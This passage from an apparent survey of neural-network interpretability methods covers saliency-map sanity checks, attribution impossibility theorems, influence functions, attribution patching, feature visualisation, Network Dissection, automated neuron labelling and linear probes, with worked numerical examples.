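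Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method, avoids zero gradients differently. It starts with the output score, called "relevance", and distributes it backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. *RelP* (2025) describes the guiding principle as conservation, since each layer passes on all the relevance it received until the total reaches the inputs. The sharing rule varies with the type of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the result depends on a network's wiring as well as on its answers. The functions ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) are always equal. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both, but relevance propagation scores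 the two versions differently. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose, since somebody who wants to know how a network reaches its answers might well want different explanations for different wiring.

### Maps of networks that had learned nothing

By 2018 there were many ways to draw a saliency map, and researchers had often chosen between them by how appealing the pictures looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that works even when nobody knows the right explanation. The test is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. A random network has learned nothing about birds, so if its map of a bird looks the same as before, the original map can't have shown what the trained network had learned.

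The researchers randomised the weights in stages, from the output layer back to the input. They did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier, and also tested smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and items of clothing. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures instead. They trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

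| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in the pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map of where the last convolutional layer supported the answer | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop | Failed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradient, or average gradient, times the pixel's value | Mixed: the signs changed but the picture looked much the same |

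Guided Backprop maps barely changed no matter how much of the network was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. Objects have edges, so a drawing of the edges makes a convincing explanation of almost any answer. The mixed results have a simpler cause, which is that a picture usually remains visible after it is multiplied by random numbers.

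Integrated gradients had looked worse at first. An earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that explanations of trained and random networks look similar and are also similar by numerical measures. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, defended the method they had helped to invent. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, the method gives these pixels a score of zero for every network, so any two maps agree on most pixels. The workshop paper had also ignored the signs of the scores. Restoring them reduced the correlation between the maps of the trained and random networks to 0. Leaving out the black pixels but still ignoring the signs reduced it to about 0.4, which is roughly the correlation between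 two random lists of numbers after both are multiplied by the same picture. Sundararajan and Taly added that this didn't show the method to be trustworthy.

*Sanity Checks* then reported the correlations with and without signs, and kept to the narrower point that a person could easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation. Both sides seem right. The numbers do depend on the network, but someone looking at a map of absolute values can't see that.

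*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defended Guided Backprop by showing that the outcome of the test depends on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted that object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the test itself. Several of them had helped to develop relevance propagation, which also tends to score badly on it. They proved that the usual measure of similarity between maps favours noise. Two unrelated noise patterns are about as dissimilar as maps can be, so a method that drew pure noise would score very well. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond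 to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

As an alternative, they used an occlusion test, which blurs parts of the picture in order of their scores and measures how quickly the network's output falls. On this test, Guided Backprop and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the earlier ranking. But as Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out in 2017, an altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone.

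In the last stage of the original experiment, every layer was random and the Guided Backprop map still looked the same, so the argument about intact lower layers, though a good one, doesn't cover that result. Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence in a method's favour, since a method that produced only noise would also pass. Failing it with a completely random network is a better reason not to rely on a method for ordinary photographs. The test doesn't show whether a map would help anyone find a fault. Other researchers examined that question by planting faults.

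### What a complete set of scores leaves open

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival. They argue that such inferences are unreliable.

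The saturated network shows why. At x = 2, any complete method must give x a score of 1, because x is the only input and the output has risen by 1. A user might conclude that raising x further would raise the output, but it would have no effect. The gradient of 0, which looked like a failure earlier, is correct about this. The hallway light shows the opposite mistake. The light is off when both switches are up and when both are down. If "both down" is the baseline, the two scores for "both up" must add up to 0, and any method that treats the switches alike must give 0 to each. A user might conclude that changing either switch would have no effect, but lowering either one would turn the light on.

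Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, where "linear" means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Imagine using a score to decide whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. Call the worst-case chance of recognising a rise the specificity, and the worst-case chance of recognising a fall the sensitivity. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. The theorem states that

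specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof uses the fact that the scores must account for the whole difference from the baseline. For any behaviour near the input and any score, one can bend the function somewhere between the input and the baseline until it produces that score, without changing the behaviour near the input. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have identical scores. The proof requires a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input and a type of model flexible enough to bend this way, such as a network of ReLU neurons.

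The theorem covers the worst case, and training might rarely produce such functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, chose 20 examples, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the effects with those predicted from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The gradient is provably reliable for sufficiently small changes, but for larger ones the researchers recommend changing the input many times and running the model on each version, as LIME does.

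Sarpong and Commey (2026) reply in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that users have been asking the wrong question, because a score means something only relative to the choices behind it, such as the baseline, the path, and how the method represents an absent input. They want researchers to report those choices along with the map. Differences in these choices would also account for much of the disagreement between methods. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it does little to help the person running a clinical trial, who wants to know what changing a rule would do.

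Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the requirements are at fault instead. They show that any method satisfying completeness, linearity, and a rule that an input with no effect scores zero must give roughly the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The approximation is close when the function is nearly straight. Methods that look different therefore share the same weaknesses. They keep linearity, drop the other two requirements, and build scores from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One version averages the output over all values of the other inputs. For the hallway light, however, this gives each switch 0.5 whether it is up or down, so dropping completeness does not by itself fix a method that gives each switch one number.

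Because an output can depend on a combination of inputs, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring inputs in groups. It proves that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that group scores can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking taken from a single model can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. It also reports that the input SHAP ranked first changed in 68% of 77 public datasets, and suggests averaging the scores of many models. Averaging gives a steadier account of the data, but an auditor usually has to explain the one deployed model.

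The gradient succeeds only within narrow limits. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be computing. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point reveals little about a curve that can bend arbitrarily sharply. They also work out conditions under which explanations become informative. An attribution needs some outside knowledge of how simple the model is, and people lack that knowledge for large networks.

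### Which training examples mattered

Instead of asking which pixels produced an answer, one can ask which training examples did. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), adapted an old tool from statistics for this purpose. The direct approach is to remove an example, train the network again and see what changes, but that takes a full training run for every example. An influence function estimates the result from the network that already exists:

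change in test error ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the removed example, n is the number of training examples, and ∇L is the gradient of the error on one example with respect to the weights. H is the curvature of the average training error, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. The gradient for z measures how strongly that example pulled on the weights. Dividing by the curvature converts this pull into the distance the weights would move if z were removed, and the gradient for the test case converts that movement into a change in error.

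A model with a single weight, which gives the same number for every input, shows how this works. Trained on the values 1, 2 and 6 to minimise squared error, it gives their average, 3. Without the 6, it would give 1.5, a change of −1.5. The gradient for the 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6 and the curvature is 2, so the formula predicts a change of (1/3) × (−6/2) = −1. The estimate is wrong because the formula treats removal as a very small change in how much an example counts, and here the removed example is a third of the data. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

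Deep networks are a bigger problem for influence functions than small datasets are. The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, convex loss, which it often hasn't. It also uses the loss's curvature, which for a network with a million weights is a matrix with a trillion entries. Basu, Pope and Feizi, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones.

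In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic nevertheless applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the curvature. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the text being studied rather than just its wording. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) ranked five million training documents by their influence on two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents. For mathematical questions it usually didn't, and the influential documents tended to demonstrate a method, for example in a formula or code. This suggests that the models had learned procedures instead of looking up answers. However, checking the estimates by retraining models of that size thousands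 of times is impractical.

As training sets grow, outputs may also depend less on any single example, even though they still depend on the data as a whole. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) avoids the approximation by using groups of image generators trained on different parts of the data, so that researchers can remove an example's effect by switching off the generators trained on it. Removing single examples changed the generated images less as the training set grew, and the paper describes 14 generated digits as unattributable.

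### The same approximation inside the network

A neuron's activation is an input to the later layers, so the methods for scoring pixels can also score the parts of a network. Circuit researchers needed such scores because their standard experiment, activation patching, is slow. A researcher records a language model's activations on "The capital of Italy is", then runs the model on "The capital of France is" with one component's activation replaced by the recorded value. If the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" drops, that component carried information about the country. Each component needs a separate run for each prompt, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains, so testing 10,000 components on 1,000 prompts takes ten million runs.

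Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the same effects with a gradient. Let L be the measure of interest (here, the preference for "Paris"), a the component's activation in the current run, and a* its recorded value from the other run. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(a*) ≈ L(a) + (a* − a) · ∂L/∂a

and the estimated effect of the patch is the last term, the difference in activation times the gradient. This is the expansion that Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013, with an activation in place of a picture and a second run in place of a baseline. One backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which for 1,000 prompts means 3,000 passes instead of ten million. It has become a standard step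 in automated searches for circuits and in large-scale circuit tracing, the line of work that produced attribution graphs.

Attribution patching has the same weakness as the earlier gradient methods because it uses the same mathematics. For example, if the activation is the x in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it might be 2 in one run and 0 in the other. Patching the 0 into the first run lowers the output by 1, but the estimated change is 0 because the gradient at 2 is 0. Patching the 2 into the second run raises the output by 1, but the estimate is 2 because the gradient at 0 is 1 and is multiplied by the difference of 2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) credits Kramár and colleagues with identifying this kind of mismatch in 2024, along with cancellation, in which a component's positive and negative effects nearly offset each other, so a small error in either can hide the component.

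Integrated gradients help here for the same reason as before. Hanna and colleagues (2024) averaged the gradient along the path from one run's activations to the other's. In the example, this gives the correct answer in both directions. They applied it to edge attribution patching, a version that scores the connections between components, and *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that this made the circuits more faithful. Each additional point along the path requires more computation.

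Relevance propagation has made a comeback as well. Relevance patching keeps the difference in activation but replaces the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the score as

(a* − a) · ∂L_rep/∂a

where L_rep is the same measure, calculated through a replacement model. The replacement gives identical outputs, but its backward pass follows the rules of relevance propagation, for instance by treating certain quantities as constants. The *RelP* paper compared the estimates with full activation patching in GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, on a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the outputs of the model's layers of ordinary neurons, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, which is to say none, and relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. The paper chose this comparison to show off its method,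 so the gap is probably smaller elsewhere. It also found relevance patching about as good as integrated gradients at finding faithful circuits, without the extra passes. The sharing rules that Sundararajan and colleagues criticised for depending on a network's wiring have thus proved useful to people who study the wiring.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature and can help where a network bends smoothly. The extra term wouldn't help in the one-neuron example, because a ReLU is straight on either side of its corner. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures some effects exactly by full patching and tests whether the errors found there can correct the remaining estimates, after accounting for the compute the measurements use. It also warns that accurate scores for single components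 don't guarantee a faithful circuit. In the hallway light example, starting with both switches down, raising either one alone changes the output by exactly 1, but raising both changes it by 0.

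## Finding what a single neuron responds to

Attribution can show that a neuron matters to an answer, but not what the neuron detects. Researchers investigate that by looking for inputs that make the neuron as active as possible. They can construct such inputs or search a large collection of existing ones. A person or, often in recent years, another model then has to describe what the inputs have in common.

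In an image classifier, "neuron" here usually means a detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. Its activations form a map of where it responds.

### Constructing an image from noise

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the name activation maximisation to the search for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

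where h(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit, the search could often raise the activation forever just by making the pixel values larger. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the trained network and calculate the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to each pixel.
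3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm is ρ again.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising noticeably.

Suppose a neuron adds up two pixels with weights of 3 and 4, and the image's norm must be 1. With pixel values of 1 and 0, the activation is 3. The gradient is the pair of weights. Adding a tenth of it to the pixel values gives 1.3 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.96 and 0.29, and the activation rises to about 4.0. Further steps lead to 0.6 and 0.8, where the activation reaches its maximum of 5. The final image is a scaled copy of the weights, as it always is for a neuron connected directly to the pixels. For neurons in deeper layers, nobody can find the image just by looking at the weights, so the search is useful.

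Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images for each neuron in small networks trained on handwritten digits or on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. To their surprise, most starting images led to roughly the same pattern. This consistency has not held for large image classifiers. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a neuron for which slightly different starting images and objectives produced cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees.

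### Keeping the image natural

On a large classifier, the plain procedure produces an image that looks almost like static. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, describes the result as an optical illusion for neural networks. The image is full of rapid changes from one pixel to the next, which excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer.

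Images optimized to activate a neuron can develop a checkerboard pattern, partly because of how the network shrinks a picture as it processes it. A detector that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others only once. The gradient is therefore stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, and following it for many steps produces the pattern. Olah and his co-authors did not claim to understand the effect fully.

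The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural images:

x* = arg max [h(x) − λR(x)]

Here R measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the weight given to R. For example, R can be the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 then has a penalty of 3, and a row with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. A drawback is that this R also penalizes genuine edges, such as the one in the second row.

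In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka made the method famous with their DeepDream pictures. They also introduced shifting the image slightly before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it activates the network in several positions. DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer. The gradient of a square is twice the activation, so a neuron at 3 is pushed three times as hard as a neuron at 1, and whatever the layer already detects grows stronger. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties to get more recognisable images, and offered a tool for watching a network's activations respond to live webcam video.

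By 2017 there were many such techniques, and *Feature Visualization* arranged them by how strongly they constrain the image. The weaker ones penalise rapid changes between neighbouring pixels or apply small random shifts, rotations or rescalings. The strongest use a second network, trained on photographs, to generate the image. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network. An image made with no constraint reflects only the neuron but is unreadable, so every readable visualisation depends partly on the researcher's choice of constraint.

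### Searching for real examples

The strongest constraint is to accept only real pictures. Researchers run a dataset through the network and keep the pictures that activate a neuron most, which they call its top-activating examples. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) had people name what these pictures had in common and recorded the share that fitted the name. For about 60% of the neurons in each layer, at least three quarters of the pictures fitted. One of the networks had been trained only to recognise kinds of place, without any object labels, yet some of its neurons responded to objects such as table lamps.

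Erhan and colleagues had already listed the difficulties of using real examples. Somebody has to decide how many examples to keep and work out what they share, and it is hard to see which part of each picture activated the neuron. If every skier in the dataset is standing on snow, the examples can't show whether a neuron detects skiers or snow. A constructed image might contain only the skier or only the snow.

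Real examples offer more variety than a constructed image, which usually shows one extreme case. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron for which that case was misleading. The image resembled the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers constructed several images together, favouring differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron mostly confirmed that it responded to this texture, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour much like a dog's coat.

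Both methods focus on the neuron's highest activations, which can hide what it does. In the first hallway network, p counts the raised switches and q detects when both are up. Both neurons are most active with both switches up, so they have the same constructed input and the same top example. Only a moderate case, with one switch up, distinguishes them, because p is then 1 and q is 0.

### Network Dissection

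Naming neurons by eye is slow, and people tend to see what they expect. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced human judgement with a dataset in which people had already marked where 1,197 concepts appear, in most cases pixel by pixel. The concepts ranged from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

For each neuron, the method finds the cut-off that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset, and treats the neuron as active wherever it is above the cut-off. It then compares the active region with the region of each concept:

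IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

IoU stands for intersection over union, with pixels counted across the whole dataset. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, people have marked 800 pixels as "dog", and 300 pixels are in both regions. The two regions together cover 1,000 + 800 − 300 = 1,500 pixels, so the score is 300/1,500 = 0.2. The neuron is labeled with the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

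That threshold is low. In this example, an overlap of 70 pixels would pass, even though 93% of the neuron's active pixels would fall outside any dog. But the neuron's 1,000 active pixels are only 0.5% of the 200,000 total, so if the dog pixels were scattered at random, the expected overlap would be 4 pixels. A match is therefore good evidence that the neuron has something to do with dogs, but weak evidence that it is a dog detector.

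The share of neurons that match a concept varies widely by network and layer. The best figures come from a check with human raters on AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, here trained to recognise places. The raters confirmed that people could describe 194 of the 256 neurons in the last of these layers. They accepted Network Dissection's names for 71% of those 194 neurons, or about 54% of the layer. In the lowest layer, they accepted names for only about 22% of the neurons, partly because the dataset had few suitable words for simple patterns. Freiesleben notes that in ResNet, a deeper network in which the method found more concepts, only a small fraction of neurons scored above 0.04 for any concept. About a quarter of the concepts matched at least one neuron, and as many as 37 neurons matched "airplane". Even the best examples shown scored only about 0.3.

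Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons are more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons, since an earlier study had found them equally meaningful. They replaced the last convolutional layer's 256 activations with 256 random mixtures of them, a "rotation" that loses no information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons. In the journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the later layers on rotated and on unrotated activations and got almost the same accuracy, 51.7% and 51.9%. Single neurons in these networks were therefore easier to interpret than random mixtures, but the networks' accuracy hardly depended on this.

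Carefully chosen combinations of neurons can do better than either. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies Network Dissection, with its threshold of 0.04, to learned combinations. Of 512 combinations in a small ResNet, 407 passed, covering 269 concepts. Using combinations is one way to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Network Dissection has stayed within computer vision because, as *CoSy* (2024) points out, it needs images with concepts marked pixel by pixel.

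### Whether the neuron does what its name suggests

A neuron labelled "airplane" might still be a poor detector of aeroplanes. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of how selective a neuron is. Some measures use only the pictures that activate the neuron most. If 50 of the top 60 show lamps, the neuron scores 0.83 for lamps, even if it doesn't respond to thousands of other lamps. Other measures count how many members of a category the neuron responds to and how often it responds to something else. On these, even the most selective neurons missed many members, responded to many pictures from other categories, or both. The same was true of neurons that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors.

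How well a neuron appears to detect an object depends heavily on the measure used. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an aeroplane neuron with an overlap score of 0.09 in VGG-16, a network trained to recognise places. A simple threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the accuracy on aeroplanes and the accuracy on other objects. The neuron clearly carries information about aeroplanes, but only two of the 1,000 categories in the test collection were aeroplanes. If the error rate was the same for aeroplanes and other objects, and all categories were the same size, only about one in 85 of the pictures above the threshold would show an aeroplane.

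According to Freiesleben, a neuron represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it damages whatever the network does with that concept. Activation maximisation and Network Dissection test only the first condition. He cites an earlier experiment in which removing neurons reduced accuracy on the affected category by only about 8% on average.

Bau and colleagues had more success by removing several neurons at a time. For each category of place, they ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by how much accuracy fell when each was removed. The four most important neurons for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then set neurons to zero and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from other places, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

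| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 neurons barely affected the network's accuracy over all 365 categories, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held for the other categories. This is strong evidence that recognizing each category depends mostly on a few neurons. It is weaker evidence that the neurons' names describe what they contribute, because the researchers chose the neurons by the damage their removal caused and looked at the names afterwards. A neuron that matches "snow" might help by detecting something else common at ski resorts, such as bright, empty slopes.

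Image generators allow a more direct test, because the effect of a neuron is visible in the picture. In a network that generated pictures of churches, removing 20 "tree" neurons removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating "door" neurons added doors in sensible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky.

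### Testing the pictures on people

Researchers had used feature visualisations for years before anyone measured whether the pictures helped people predict a neuron's behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using neurons from many layers of the classifier InceptionV1. Participants saw two new photographs, one that activated a neuron strongly and one that activated it very little, and had to choose the strongly activating one. They also saw reference images for the same neuron, which were either synthetic images made by the method in *Feature Visualization* or photographs from the dataset. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23.

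| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Experiment 2: nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Experiment 2: one strongest | about 65% | 73% |

Guessing would score 50%, and participants with no reference images did little better. The synthetic images helped, but the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked neurons at random or used ones that earlier work had singled out as easy to interpret. This is evidence against the complaint that published visualisations succeed only because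 somebody selected them.

The participants were making predictions about photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is reasonable for everyday use, but an auditor may care more about inputs that nobody has collected, which no gallery of dataset examples can include. The experiment did not test whether synthetic images would reveal them. It also used photographs from opposite ends of each neuron's range, so the scores are close to the best that people could be expected to achieve. Distinguishing p from q in the hallway network requires judging the middle of the range.

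Two later findings were discouraging. Robert Geirhos, who had worked on this study, found with other colleagues that a visualisation can misrepresent how a network processes ordinary images. Zimmermann and colleagues ran similar tests with human participants and found that larger vision models were no easier to interpret than smaller ones.

### Labels written by another model

Activation maximisation suits images because pixels can change gradually. Text is made of discrete words, so researchers who study it have relied mainly on examples. A textbook chapter, also called *Feature Visualization*, describes early work in which some neurons in a text network fired at the end of a line and others inside web addresses.

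Large language models have far too many neurons for people to examine by hand. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Others now do the same for features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new passages.

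Researchers commonly score the predictions in two ways. In simulation scoring, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) implements it, the second model predicts a strength from 0 to 10 for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation with the true activations. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 5 and 10 for true activations of 0, 1 and 2 score a perfect 1. In detection scoring, the second model predicts only which passages activate the feature. Researchers report either its accuracy or its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random active passage above a random inactive one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and also an accuracy of 0.5 when half the passages are active.

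The 87% that Korznikov and colleagues reported for their sparse model is a detection score. The test for each neuron used ten passages that activated it and ten that did not. The researchers also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons themselves and could interpret all of them. One responded to verbs of planning such as "plan" and "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story, and a third to loud noises.

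People can also use such labels. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for neurons of a sparse autoencoder trained on a system that retrieves medical texts, and judged whether each neuron would be active on a given passage. Their averaged ratings had an AUROC of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, and were right for 27 of 30 passages. All three errors were active neurons rated inactive. These results are among the best reported in 2026, but the labels were not typical, because the 30 neurons came from the 60 with the highest automated scores.

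High scores can also come from an easy test. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "Tuesday" but is labeled "days of the week". Few randomly chosen passages mention any day, so the label will separate active from inactive passages almost perfectly, although it is wrong about the other six days. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test, which includes passages that don't activate the feature but do activate a similar one, so they might well include "Wednesday". Two models write labels and test each other's, and the active passages come from the whole range of activation instead of only the strongest activations.

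*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats every label as a hypothesis and collects other ways to test it. One is to check whether the same label fits unrelated features equally well, since a label such as "words in technical writing" might pass a detection test for hundreds of features without distinguishing between them. Another is to run the whole procedure on a model with random weights, as in the randomisation test for saliency maps.

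Flaws in the test data can also make scores misleading. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns structural shortcuts in these data, which could let a scorer do well without using the label. For instance, if active passages were longer than inactive ones, the scorer could tell them apart by length alone. Repeating the test with another feature's label would show how much of the score depended on the right label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the labelling and scoring procedure. The difference between a score of 0.87 in one study and 0.80 in another may therefore reflect different prompts or passages, and researchers can compare features fairly only by using the same procedure for each.

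Even an accurate label doesn't meet Freiesleben's second demand. The survey gives the example of a feature that is active on text with a positive tone. The feature may predict the tone without the model using it to judge tone, and a detection score tests only the prediction. Strengthening the feature may make the model's writing more cheerful, but that wouldn't show that the model relies on it when reading a review.

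## Reading concepts from a network's internal state

A network may represent a property through a pattern across many neurons, none of which matches the property by itself. Researchers look for such patterns by choosing a property in advance and training a probe (a small classifier) to read it from all the activations of a layer at once. The probe's accuracy is easy to measure, but researchers have argued for years about what it means.

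### Linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied linear probes to image classifiers. Two other groups applied the same idea to language that year.

1. Run labelled inputs through a trained network and record the activations of one layer, h.
2. Fit weights W and a bias b that predict the labels from the activations.
3. Test the fitted probe on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

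The formula for the probe is

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Here Wh + b gives each possible label a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network's weights stay fixed, so the probe measures the network without changing it.

The hallway light shows why the choice of layer matters. Suppose the property is "exactly one switch is up". No linear probe can read this from the switches, because flipping a switch up would have to raise the score when the other is down and lower it when the other is up. In the hidden layer of the first network, the activations (p, q) are (0, 0) with neither switch up, (1, 0) with one up and (2, 1) with both up, so the score p − 2q − 0.5 is positive only when exactly one is up. The layer adds no information, and even discards which switch is up, but it makes this property easy to read. Alain and Bengio illustrated the same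 point with a photograph of a lion printed as the raw bytes of its file. The bytes contain everything in the picture, but a person could not easily tell from them that it shows a lion.

They put probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth, rising slightly only once. This steady improvement surprised them because training optimizes only a network's final answer.

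They also probed a small digit classifier before any training. Its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore do well on a network that has learned nothing. Saliency maps had the same problem with random networks.

### Concept activation vectors

A probe shows that a layer contains information about stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know whether stripes affect the answer "zebra". They collected photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For each zebra photograph x they then calculated

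S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the zebra score as a function of those activations. S(x) is positive if a tiny step in the striped direction raises the zebra score. The final score, called TCAV, is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If the step raises the zebra score for 82 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.82.

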